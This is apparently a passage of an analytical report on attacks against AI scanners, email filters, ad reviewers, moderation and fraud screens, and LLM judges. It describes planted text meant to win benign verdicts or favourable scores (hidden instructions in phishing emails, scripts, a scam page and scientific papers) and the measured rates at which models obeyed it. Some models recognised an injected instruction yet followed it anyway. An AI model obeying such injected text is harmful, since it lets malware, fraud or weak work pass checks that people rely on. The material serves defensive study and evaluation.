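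Other attackers have tried similar methods. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Mac malware that tries to make AI analysis produce errors. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment asking for help to build a nuclear weapon. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but this doesn't show whether any scanner refused to analyse the script.

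Showing that text like this fooled a working scanner would require the scanner's verdicts on the same file with and without the text. The public reports on these cases don't include both verdicts. They also describe only files that somebody caught, so they would tend to leave out successful attacks. Controlled tests provide the best evidence of how much the text matters.

### Cloudflare's experiment

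Cloudflare's researchers took 100 Workers that the company had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third were proxies. The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments at random points in each script, in English and four other languages, and tested 23 versions of every script. Seven unnamed models classified the scripts as malicious or benign.

The researchers made 18,400 calls to the models. Testing 100 scripts in 23 versions each would take 16,100 calls for seven models and exactly 18,400 for eight, so one model or setting may be missing from the published results. The published results for comments in English are as follows.

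| Model | Detection, no added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. None of the frontier models did worse with comments than without. Each figure rests on about 100 verdicts, so a change of three to five points could be chance, but a 23-point drop is too large for that. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they had without any. Cloudflare thinks the models treated so much repetition as a sign of fraud.

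The 90% figure is strange, though, because only 67 of the scripts were smaller than 3 MB. Even if this model caught all of those, it must have flagged about 23 of the 33 larger ones, while the seven models on average flagged 17.6% of the larger scripts. This model had the smallest capacity of the seven and could read at most 376 KB of a script. It may have tended to flag any large, hard-to-read file on the basis of a fragment. If so, the comments reversed verdicts that had little to do with the malicious code.

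The experiment included no harmless scripts, so it could not test that explanation or measure the models' false alarm rates. One model flagged 68% of the scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82% of those with 1,000 Russian comments. If ordinary Russian comments have a similar effect on harmless scripts, which the experiment didn't test, developers who write in Russian will get more false alarms.

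### Sparse comments and large files

Cloudflare also concludes that reassuring comments work best in small quantities. The models detected 67.3% of scripts when the researchers had added no comments, but 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the script, a range the company calls the "bypass zone". Detection was 77.0% when comments made up 1% to 10% of the script, 97.9% at 25% to 50%, and 98.9% above 50%. Cloudflare argues that a few comments nudge a model towards a benign verdict, but many reveal the attack.

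But the percentage depends on the size of the script as well as the number of comments. Twenty comments of 200 characters each would make up 29% of a script with 10,000 characters of code, but only 0.1% of one with 4 million. The group with sparse comments must therefore contain a disproportionate number of large scripts, and the group with dense comments must consist mostly of small ones.

Cloudflare published detection rates by size as well, and they suggest that this matters a great deal.

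| Script size | Scripts | No added comments | 1 comment | 20 comments | Change with 20 comments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% | +4.9 |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% | −7.2 |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% | +2.5 |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% | −5.4 |

Without added comments, the detection rate ranged from 100% for scripts of 100 to 500 KB to 17.6% for those above 3 MB. Within a size group, 20 added comments changed the rate by −7.2 to +4.9 percentage points. The largest change came from a group of only three scripts and amounted to two or three verdicts.

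File size alone could explain the sparse-comment group's low detection rate of 53.3%. Before the researchers added anything to the scripts, the models flagged 17.6% of those above 3 MB and about 91% of the rest. If just over half of the group's verdicts were on scripts above 3 MB, its detection rate would be 53.3% even if comments had no effect. Scripts of that size make up a third of the whole set, and one would expect a higher share in a group that tends to contain larger files.

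The high figures have a similar explanation. Scripts that are more than a quarter comments are nearly always small, and the models already flagged 94% to 100% of small scripts without comments, so suspicion of the comments can account for only the last few percentage points.

Comparing the same scripts with and without comments avoids the problem. Weighting each size group by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% with no added comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20, so on average the comments made almost no difference. They may still matter in the largest scripts, where detection fell by nearly a third, from 17.6% to 12.3%. The cheaper model that did much worse with 20 comments could account for all of that fall. Detection rates by comment percentage within each size group would show whether comments matter, but Cloudflare has not published them.

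Cloudflare considers file size its most important finding. Programmers often *bundle* their own code with the libraries it depends on, which can bury a few malicious lines in several megabytes of harmless code. Some of these files exceed a model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once, but the models also missed malicious code in files that fit. The researchers varied the comments in a script but not its size, so something else about the large scripts, such as the kind of abuse, may have contributed to the misses.

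Large files are also a problem for npm scanners, which often skip them entirely, according to Noirot Ferrand and colleagues. In June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads, and encoded their code as a list of over 1.3 million numbers in a 4.5 MB file.

### Countermeasures and the evidence they remove

Cloudflare recommends removing comments and replacing variable names with neutral ones before analysis. When a file is too long, operators should choose which parts to cut, keeping working code over boilerplate and libraries. They should also ask the model about specific kinds of abuse and compare any claims of safety with what the code does.

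The company calls comment removal highly effective but gives no detection rates for any of these measures. Removing comments, like hiding a pull request's description, can at best restore the verdict the model would give on the code alone. Even without added comments, these models missed about a third of the scripts, including more than four-fifths of the largest.

Removing text also removes evidence, because a message to an AI reviewer is a good reason to suspect a file, as Cohen argues and the detection of the npm package illustrates. An operator can keep that evidence by using ordinary software to search for such messages before removing the comments and giving the code to the model. Fetterman considers the messages always detectable because they have to be in plain text. A search would also find honest packages that contain instructions for AI tools, so a match calls for a closer look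 but does not by itself justify rejection. Removing comments would miss some messages, such as the sentence in the npm package, which was stored text and not a comment.

The other measures have similar drawbacks. Replacing variable names with neutral ones stops a friendly name from influencing the model, but it also hides names that reveal what the code is for. Cutting out library code is safe only if the attacker has not altered the library. A model asked only about phishing may correctly answer "no" for a script that is an abusive proxy. Checking claims against the code, much as Melo and colleagues propose for pull requests, loses the least information, but the model has to read the attacker's text to do it.

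Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured this trade-off with a program that prepares JavaScript files for a scanner. It decodes disguised code and separates bundled libraries, then removes comments and code that appears irrelevant to any sensitive operation, and shortens long names and pieces of text. If the result is still too long, the scanner receives only the three parts that look most relevant to a security check.

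They tested it on 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens each, using two kinds of scanner and three models. Miss rates fell from 28–40% to 16–22%, and false alarm rates stayed below 3%. Some of the remaining misses occurred because the malicious part ranked fourth and never reached the scanner.

The preparation was less useful for ordinary files. Across all 4,884 files, most of them short enough to read whole, it raised one scanner's miss rate from 9.5% to 13.1%. The researchers conclude that it suits large files but would do harm if operators applied it to every file.

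### When the scanner gives no verdict

At 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models in Cloudflare's experiment sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its detection rates by comment percentage. That is reasonable for studying what models conclude when they answer, but it can hide failures that matter to an operator. Suppose a scanner examines 100 harmful scripts, flags 70, passes 10 and gives no usable answer for 20. Excluding the 20 failures gives a detection rate of 87.5%. But if the surrounding software allows everything the scanner does not flag, 30 of the 100 scripts get through.

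Noirot Ferrand and colleagues instead counted every unread file as benign, because at npm's scale there would be too many for people to check by hand. This gives a realistic miss rate for an operator who lets unread files through. The same rule would be a poor one for the scanner itself, because an attacker could then get malware approved just by stopping the scanner from giving an answer.

Software that allows only "malicious" and "benign" verdicts will misrecord a refusal. A refusal is not evidence that the file is harmless, because the analysis may never have started or a filter may have deleted it. It also does not prove that the file is malicious, since a legitimate biology package could contain material that triggers the same filter. A timeout, likewise, may be an ordinary fault. Operators therefore need a third category, *not assessed*, and should record the reason with it, such as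 a refusal, an unreadable answer, a timeout or a file that was too large. A partly read file, such as a 4 MB script of which the model saw only 376 KB, also belongs in this category unless the scanner found something malicious in the part it read.

A file in this category still needs a verdict. Cohen recommends sending it to a rule-based scanner, a person, or a sandbox, which is an isolated system where software can run without doing damage. Zscaler likewise advises operators to escalate a file after a refusal and never to clear it. A different model may be enough, since several models in Cohen's tests read the file that others would not. Asking the same model again might fix a garbled answer, but a filter that reacted to the text once will probably react again.

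These extra checks take time. The scanners that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested could not read up to 3.3% of all files in their original form, or up to 31% of large ones. ESET warns that attackers could also deliberately push files into human review to cause delays. Automatic checks should therefore handle as many unassessed files as possible before people review the rest. Zscaler also recommends that organisations wait before installing newly released packages, which would give the slower checks time to finish.

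## Email filters, advertisement review, content moderation and fraud screening

AI models also give or influence verdicts in systems that screen material before it reaches the public. Four of these systems handle very different items.

| System | What the submitter provides | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | A message with its links and attachments | Delivery to an inbox, where a person or an AI assistant reads it |
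| Advertisement review | An advertisement and the web page it leads to | Display to the platform's users |
| Content moderation | A post, or an answer written by a chatbot | Publication, or display to the chatbot's user |
| Fraud screening | An identity document, insurance claim, loan file or set of transactions | An open account, a payment, a loan or a closed alert |

Security companies have published many examples of manipulative emails. The best-documented advertisement case is a single web page, and studies of fraud screening rarely include anyone trying to fool the model.

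### Emails with text for the filter

Email programs display messages using HTML, the markup language of web pages. A sender can include text too small or faint for a person to notice, but a filter that reads the HTML still receives it.

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email of 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. The email contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify it as benign, along with a ready-made assessment that gave it a low risk rating. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, then downloaded a second file containing similar text. StrongestLayer, the company that analysed the email, presented it as an attempt to get past AI scanners, but the report names no scanner that approved it.

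Such direct instructions seem to be rare in email. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, wrote in May 2026 that they seldom saw the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines, and put it at less than 1%. The most common kind they found contained no instructions. Attackers had padded phishing emails with hidden, harmless text so that the message as a whole would resemble legitimate mail. The text came from an Adidas newsletter in one case and a romance novel in another. Bertiger and Wescott think enough padding could change a verdict if the other signs of phishing are weak. Sublime's system flagged both emails, and its AI analyst identified the irrelevant story in one of them as an evasion technique.

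A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, stated that attempts to get benign verdicts from AI security tools made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing. Sublime uses the term broadly. Newsletter copy contains no instructions to a model, so under the narrower definition used here most of these emails contain camouflage and no prompt injection. The statement about motive still holds, because attackers also add the padding to get a message passed. But the statement describes a share of what Sublime detected, so it doesn't show how many emails contain such text. The mix may also have changed since then. In October 2026 Sublime Security published a report on an invoice fraud campaign with injected text for AI agents that handle email.

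Scholten and Filar's own example was a more elaborate phishing email, with hidden text that imitated browser data and an AI assistant's reasoning. The imitation makes sense, since Ye and colleagues found that models judge where text comes from largely by how it sounds. Sublime's analyst flagged the email anyway, with plenty of evidence besides the hidden text, including a sender with no previous contact with the company and a "document" link that led through a Google address to a malicious site.

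"We did not see it work," Wescott told IT Brew about the padding tactic, though he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen unique cases in the week of the interview. This is only modest evidence that the tactic fails, because a successful email could easily go unnoticed and he was speaking only about his own company's product.

### Counting hidden text in email

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports that, since April, the company has detected more than a million retail-themed phishing emails with hidden padding meant to mislead filters. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, presents these detections as evasions and adds that AI defences were failing to detect the threat. Barracuda's count can't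 be used to calculate a miss rate because it leaves out similar emails that got through.

Padding is also an old tactic. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* tracked its use from March 2024 to July 2025 and found that senders used it partly to confuse software that detects an email's language. The hidden text in the Booking.com email included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably for the same reason. Padding in a 2026 email may therefore be meant for a language model, an older filter or both, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the text alone.

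A Microsoft investigation shows how easily a count of AI attacks can go wrong. Its researchers were looking for emails that hid instructions to AI assistants in a particular set of invisible characters. Their first detection rule kept catching innocent messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. After they fixed the rule, matches jumped from roughly 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day.

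The researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI system. The senders were using the characters to break up financial words that filters look for. Anyone who had relied on the rule's matches would have reported a phishing campaign about business loans as an enormous attack on AI assistants.

The campaign stayed at a high volume for about three months and reached 2.37 million messages on its busiest day. Microsoft's filter flagged over 99% of the messages using checks that did not depend on the invisible characters, such as those on the sender's reputation and the links. One per cent of the busiest day's volume would still be about 24,000 emails, although other checks may have caught some of them.

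The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gave messages the same verdict with and without the characters. The public reports on malware lack this kind of paired comparison, but ActiveCampaign gave no figures. Identical verdicts can also both be wrong, and the campaign did go out through the company's service.

### When an assistant summarises the inbox

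After a message passes the filter, a second AI system may process it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports Barracuda's analysis of an email with one lure for the recipient and another for the assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. The email came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that rely on reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, so a filter could not easily inspect it, but the email gave the recipient the password.

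Barracuda says the hidden text could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. It does not report that any assistant did so, or how widespread the campaign was. An assistant is an attractive target because its operator probably built it to save time and gave little thought to phishing. Yet a recipient who reads "urgent invoice from a supplier" in a summary may assume that somebody has checked the message.

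Email filters have an advantage over package scanners because they can evaluate the version of a message that the recipient sees. Microsoft's filter can take a picture of an email and extract only the visible text, while Barracuda advises operators to remove hidden elements before an AI system reads the message. A difference between the visible text and the full text is useful evidence of an attack, but not proof, since legitimate newsletters often hide a line of preview text. The filter still needs the HTML because a picture of a button does not show where its link leads.

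### The advertisement for military glasses

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, describes a scam page that the group first reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text was disguised as new instructions for an AI system that reviews advertisements, and included the claim that a compliance team had already validated the content. In SEVRA-BENCH, claims of earlier approval were among the most effective framings against the weaker code reviewers.

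Unit 42's heading describes this as the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement review, but in the text below it, the group says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed advertisement checker. It names no platform that received the advertisement and reports no verdict. The case therefore establishes that somebody published a scam page with text intended for an AI reviewer, but not that any AI system reviewed the page. Even proof that the advertisement had run would not show that the hidden text worked, because a reviewer might have approved the page without it.

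Unit 42 also reports that bypassing AI content moderation, the aim in this case, made up 9.5% of the attacker intentions in its data. It was the third most common category, after irrelevant output (28.6%) and data destruction (14.2%). Unit 42 does not state how many cases these percentages represent, so 9.5% could mean two cases or two thousand.

### How common such text is on the web

Two larger studies searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection at 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the archive's October 2025 edition. The researchers reviewed 27,860 matches, discarded tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

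Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish, and 4,093 were meant to stop them from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Attempts to get a favourable judgement were much rarer, with 502 injections meant to get positive reviews and 48 meant to promote job candidates.

Google used a similar method to search several editions of the archive. Its researchers looked for known phrases, had the Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most attempts were simple, and many looked like pranks or experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases behind that increase or an overall rate.

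Neither study lists advertisement review among the purposes it found. Unit 42 drew on its own security data, which probably contains a larger share of malicious sites than a general archive. Both archive searches produce minimum figures because they find only familiar phrases on pages that a public crawler can reach. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site could show its injected text only to particular AI systems. A scam advertiser would have good reason to do that, and could also change a page after a reviewer approved it.

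### How often models follow it

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They gave each model the page in each of four formats and asked for a summary, for 5,200 trials in all. The models followed the injected text in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| What the model received | Followed the injected text | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
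| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format because removing the markup keeps the hidden words but deletes the evidence that they were hidden. The low figures for the two longest formats are partly misleading, since many of those pages exceeded a model's context window and produced no summary. In a screening system, these failures belong under "not assessed".

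Small models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of trials, and in 8% when they received plain text. Closed models such as GPT followed them in only 5 of 800 trials (0.6%) and pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials. In six trials across all the models, however, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates don't transfer directly to advertisement review. Most of the injections asked for something unrelated to a summary, such as random numbers, which a model can recognise as a departure from its task, whereas "approved" is one of the answers an advertisement reviewer's operator asked for. Bertiger and Wescott make a similar point about email, where the attacker wants an incorrect decision that is well within the system's normal behaviour. However, an advertisement reviewer has instructions to look for deception, which the models in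 this study did not have. A summarising test can't show which difference matters more.

### How a moderation judge decides

A platform that uses an LLM judge for moderation gives it the rules, the post and sometimes the surrounding conversation. The judge returns a category or a score. The platform's software uses the category, or compares the score with a threshold, to determine whether to publish the post, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Operators can also use an LLM judge to check a chatbot's answers before users see them. The user is then partly the submitter, because the user's request shapes the text the judge reads.

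*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveys research up to May 2026, including 14 sources on moderation. One describes a production system for livestreams that caught 67–76% of violations at 80% precision, meaning four in five of the streams it flagged broke the rules. In a live experiment, the system reduced views of unwanted streams by 6–8%.

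Precision and the false alarm rate can differ greatly when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 streams break the rules and the system catches 70 of them. At 80% precision, it flags about 88 streams, of which 18 are acceptable. The false alarm rate is 18 out of 9,900, or 0.2%, while the miss rate is 30%. A platform may prefer this balance because it rarely punishes honest users. But someone who posts three different violations, each with an independent 30% chance of passing, has a 66% chance of getting at least one through without any manipulation.

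Gabani's summary of the robustness evidence on moderation lists fairness audits, monitoring and methods for detecting changes in policy, but no tests in which an attacker tried to get a harmful post approved. The closest figure comes from a public competition to inject instructions into AI agents, in which all 13 leading models were vulnerable, with success rates of 0.5–8.5% per attempt.

A judge might do better or worse than those agents. Its operator can restrict its output to a few fixed categories, so injected text cannot make it send an email or reveal a secret. But this does not prevent a false pass, because "acceptable" has to be one of the categories.

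Wording can also affect moderation when nobody is attacking. One audit in the survey found that several models rated sentences in African American English as more toxic than the same sentences in Standard American English. This leads to more false alarms for honest speakers. It also means a judge's verdict depends on style, which the submitter chooses, as well as content. The audit did not test whether people who break the rules can exploit this.

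On 150,000 Reddit comments, small models trained to sort comments outperformed larger general-purpose ones, with average gains of 11.5% in accuracy and 25.7% in the share of violations caught. In the web study, small general-purpose models were the most likely to follow injected text. A model trained only to sort comments may be less likely to follow instructions in them, but neither comparison tested this.

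### Fraud screening and its missing measurements

In an identity check, the applicant typically submits a document and an image of their face. For a claim or a loan, the submitter provides forms and supporting papers. A money-laundering alert instead starts when the bank's own software flags unusual transactions. A model may then gather evidence and recommend whether to investigate further or close the case. The files can still contain text that a suspect wrote, such as the message attached to a payment, so Gabani counts prompt injection among the threats.

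Gabani's survey includes 18 sources on fraud detection and investigation. Most report how accurately a model sorted a fixed set of past cases, but far fewer report what an institution would need to know before using the model in a live system.

| Evidence | Sources that report it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Time taken per decision | 0 |
| Cost per decision in money | 0 |
| Calibration | 0 |
| Running time for a whole batch of cases | 1 |
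| Number of tokens used | 1 |
| Performance as fraud changes over time | 1 |
| Evidence from reviewers, users or whole investigations | 3 |

*Calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the cases it rates 90% likely to be fraud are fraudulent. An institution that doesn't know how well its model is calibrated cannot know how many bad files a given threshold will let through. Speed also matters because some payments need an answer within seconds, and a slow model would leave some cases unassessed.

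Most of these 18 sources include no tests under attack. One of the most detailed describes the FAA Framework, a system that investigates credit-card fraud in about seven steps per case. Its developers examined 500 investigations to see whether the system found relevant evidence and reasoned consistently. They did not test it on files containing text intended to mislead the system.

The survey is limited because one person, Gabani, classified all the sources and searched for moderation systems in production more specifically than for the speed and cost of fraud systems. It also covers card fraud and account theft at banks poorly. A spot check in July found a few newer papers that report calibration or a time limit, so some of the gaps may already be closing.

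Gabani cites no documented case of someone manipulating an AI fraud screen into approving a false identity, claim or loan. The incident reports in the survey concern AI assistants that exposed data and a hacker who used a model in an intrusion. Gabani describes public evidence about real deployments as thin and plausibly attributes this to the risk that publishing operational details would help criminals. The lack of published cases is therefore poor evidence that attacks are rare.

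Someone who wants to deceive a fraud screen may not need to address the model at all. A good enough reviewer could find the harmful code that malware has to contain, but a loan file consists of statements about the outside world, and a forged payslip can look exactly like a real one. The reviewer can check whether the figures are consistent, but only the employer or the bank can confirm that the salary is real. A better model would help catch sloppy forgeries but do little against a false file that is internally consistent.

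### Why a passed identity check is worth reselling

An email filter's approval covers one message, whereas a passed identity check usually stays attached to an account, which keeps working for whoever has the login details. Someone who buys the account can therefore benefit from the check without taking it. This is useful to people who would fail the check or who don't want their name connected with the money that passes through the account.

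Resale also lets one person get accounts through the check and another use them for fraud. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, so each verified account costs the seller $200 on average. The seller profits at any higher price, and a buyer will pay that price if the account is likely to bring in more before the bank closes it. If a stricter check cuts the success rate to one in fifty, the average cost rises to $1,000, which makes many frauds unprofitable even though the check still passes some false applicants.

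Someone can open a bank account with their own genuine passport, pass the identity check, and sell the login details the next day. The verdict was correct about the person who applied, so a more accurate reviewer would have given the same one. The bank can discover the change of user only by checking later who is using the account.

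## AI judges in peer review, compliance audits and model evaluation

An audit, unlike an email filter, produces a statement that the submitter can show to other people. A company buys a security audit so it can send the report to customers, and researchers list their accepted papers when they apply for jobs. One wrong verdict can mislead everyone who later sees it.

### How an AI judge arrives at a score

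*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM judge with a formula that simplifies to R = P(X, C), where X is the submitted work, C is the context, P is the model and R is the result. The context includes the instructions, any worked examples and usually a *rubric*, which lists the criteria and explains how to score them. A judge can score one item on its own, choose the better of two, or rank several. Some operators run the judge several times and average the scores.

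The formula helps show who could tamper with a result. A researcher who submits a paper controls X but normally has no say over C or P. A developer who uses an AI judge to test its own product may choose all three.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Most scientific conferences forbid reviewers from pasting a paper into a chatbot and submitting the output. Some reviewers do it anyway, and organisers can rarely prove it. In 2025 a researcher named Lin found many manuscripts containing hidden instructions for any AI reviewer to be favourable. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) points out that this is indirect prompt injection, because authors cannot change the prompt that a reviewer types.

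Lin did not investigate whether the hidden text worked. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, first checked whether such text reaches a model by making PDFs with words in white on white or in tiny type. ChatGPT's website and two tools that read the text stored in the file passed the hidden words on. Google's Gemini website and a tool that worked from page images did not.

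For the main experiment, Keuper drew 1,000 papers at random from the 2024 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Ten models received ICLR's rating scale and a reminder that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. They reviewed the papers unchanged, with a short favourable text added at the start, and with an unfavourable one there instead. Five of the models always used the scale correctly, and the table shows how often they gave a positive rating.

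| Model | Unchanged | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |

Human reviewers gave positive ratings in 43% of their first reviews of these papers. Four of the five models were so lenient that the favourable text could add few positive ratings. If a reviewer relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the text would have raised an author's chance of a positive rating by only six percentage points, though it may also have turned a lukewarm rating into an enthusiastic one. The unfavourable text is better evidence of how completely a sentence or two could control these models, since it reduced the rate of positive ratings to zero for all five.

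Keuper placed the text at the start of the user's message, directly before the paper. Nothing marked it as outside material, so a model could reasonably treat it as the reviewer's own opinion. This may partly explain why the effect was much larger than in the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, where models followed injected text in 1.6% of trials. Another possible reason is that a high score is a normal answer to a request for a review. The results don't carry over to every product that uses the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the text in this experiment, but the Gemini website never passed white or tiny words from uploaded papers to the model, so they couldn't have influenced a review there.

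Neither text had much effect on three other models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1. But between 56% and 70% of these models' ratings were numbers that aren't on the conference's scale, so they seem to have failed to follow the injected instructions much as they failed to follow the legitimate ones. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

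An editor might not notice a manipulated review. Keuper compared the models' summaries of the papers with human reviewers' and found that the injected text had little effect on the models' summaries. The review would still describe the paper accurately and would differ mainly in its scores and its lists of strengths and weaknesses.

### What conferences did, and the self-defence argument

Keuper notes that ICLR explicitly banned manipulative hidden instructions for its 2026 edition. Organisers can enforce such a ban with ordinary software that compares a PDF's stored text with the text visible on the page.

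The conference has also used models openly. At ICLR 2025, a model gave human reviewers feedback on about 20,000 reviews, and the reviewers who received it wrote longer, more detailed reviews. A person still chose the score, so hidden text in a paper could not directly affect the verdict.

Some commentators defend hidden instructions as self-defence against reviewers who break the rules. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes uses that fit this argument better, such as discouraging reviewers from using a model or detecting those who do. For example, hidden text can make a model include an unusual phrase in its review, which reveals that the reviewer used one. A demand for praise doesn't expose anyone and helps only the author, even when the paper is bad.

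*Publish to Perish* says this method can detect illegitimate use with certainty. That may be true when the phrase appears, but the phrase does not show how much of the review the model wrote. Its absence proves very little, because the reviewer may have used software that works from page images.

### Attacks on judges in controlled tests

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks on LLM judges and 8 defences, using 13 models in all. They assembled 2,088 tasks in translation, summarising, programming, logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. A small model wrote a deliberately poor answer to each, and people checked that it was poor. The researchers then altered these answers and gave them to the judges. In some tests the judge scored the altered answer out of ten, and in others it chose between that answer and a good one.

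On translation tasks, the most effective attack succeeded in 94.6% of the scoring tests and 51.1% of the comparisons. These percentages make the attack look more effective than it was. In the scoring tests, an attack counted as a success if the change in the judge's score exceeded the change in the answer's measured quality by any amount, so a judge that left its score unchanged counted as fooled if the alteration made the answer worse. In the comparisons, every failure to choose the good answer counted, including any that the judge would have made without an attack.

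The results for GPT-5 show how much the definition of success matters. Attacks on it succeeded 82.8% of the time on average, one of the higher rates in the study. But the average distortion, after allowing for changes in quality, was 0.118 on a scale where 1 equals ten points, or a little over one point. That could raise a borderline submission above a pass mark but would rarely be enough for a terrible one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B did worse on both measures, with a success rate of 92.1% and an average distortion of about two and a half points.

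Judges were easier to mislead when quality was partly a matter of opinion. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, they failed to choose the good answer in 74.0% of code summary comparisons and 69.6% of text summary comparisons. The rates for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge were between 28% and 31%. Reviewing a scientific paper or a security report requires both kinds of judgement, and it would make sense to check the parts that have a definite answer with calculations, tests or records.

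In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues gave one judge up to ten answers to choose from. The altered answer won less often as the number of answers grew, with the sharpest drop between two and three. They conclude that comparison gives partial protection. However, part of the drop is due to chance, since an answer picked at random would win half the time among two answers and a third of the time among three.

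### What the defences cost

Without any defence, about 60% of the attacks in the defence experiment succeeded. The table shows the results for five of the eight defences.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Blocking statistically unusual text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Asking a model to look for attacks first | 27.3% | 66.7% |
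| Marking where the submission starts and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Adding protective instructions to the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |

For the two defences that block submissions, the last column gives the share of honest answers that got through. For the others, it shows how closely the judge's scores for honest answers matched its usual ones. The defences that stopped attacks also disrupted much of the judging of honest answers, and those that left honest answers alone had no measurable effect on the attacks. Asking a model to look for attacks gave the best balance, but its false alarm rate was still 33%, which in peer review would mean accusing one honest author in three.

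The figures varied widely between the six translation directions, so the order of the three strongest defences is uncertain. The attackers in this experiment also didn't adapt to the defences, so an attacker who knew which defence a judge used might do better than those in the table.

The wording of the judge's instructions mattered at least as much as any defence. Li and colleagues compared three widely used prompts on translation tasks. The figures below show the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to choose the good answer, averaged over three attacks.

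| Judge | Plain prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.7% | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The Arena-Hard prompt was the best choice for Llama and the worst for Mistral. The researchers built their own prompt by changing one component at a time and keeping what worked. It tells the judge to write its own translation first, compare both answers with it, and explain its reasoning before choosing. The new prompt cut Mistral's failure rate to 17.5% and Qwen's to 3.6%. OpenChat, the model they had tuned it on, failed 6.1% of the time, more often than with two of the older prompts, although they write that the new prompt consistently outperforms existing ones. An operator therefore has to test the exact combination of model and prompt it plans to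 use.

### A commercial judge

Li and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud that scores text from 0 to 10, and a version called PAI-Judge Plus. The standard attacks barely changed the scores, but a combination of methods changed them more without correcting the errors in the submitted answer. Under this combined attack, PAI-Judge's overall score varied from about 4 to 8 with the length of the submission. The Plus version's score fell to about 1 at two lengths and reached about 8 at another.

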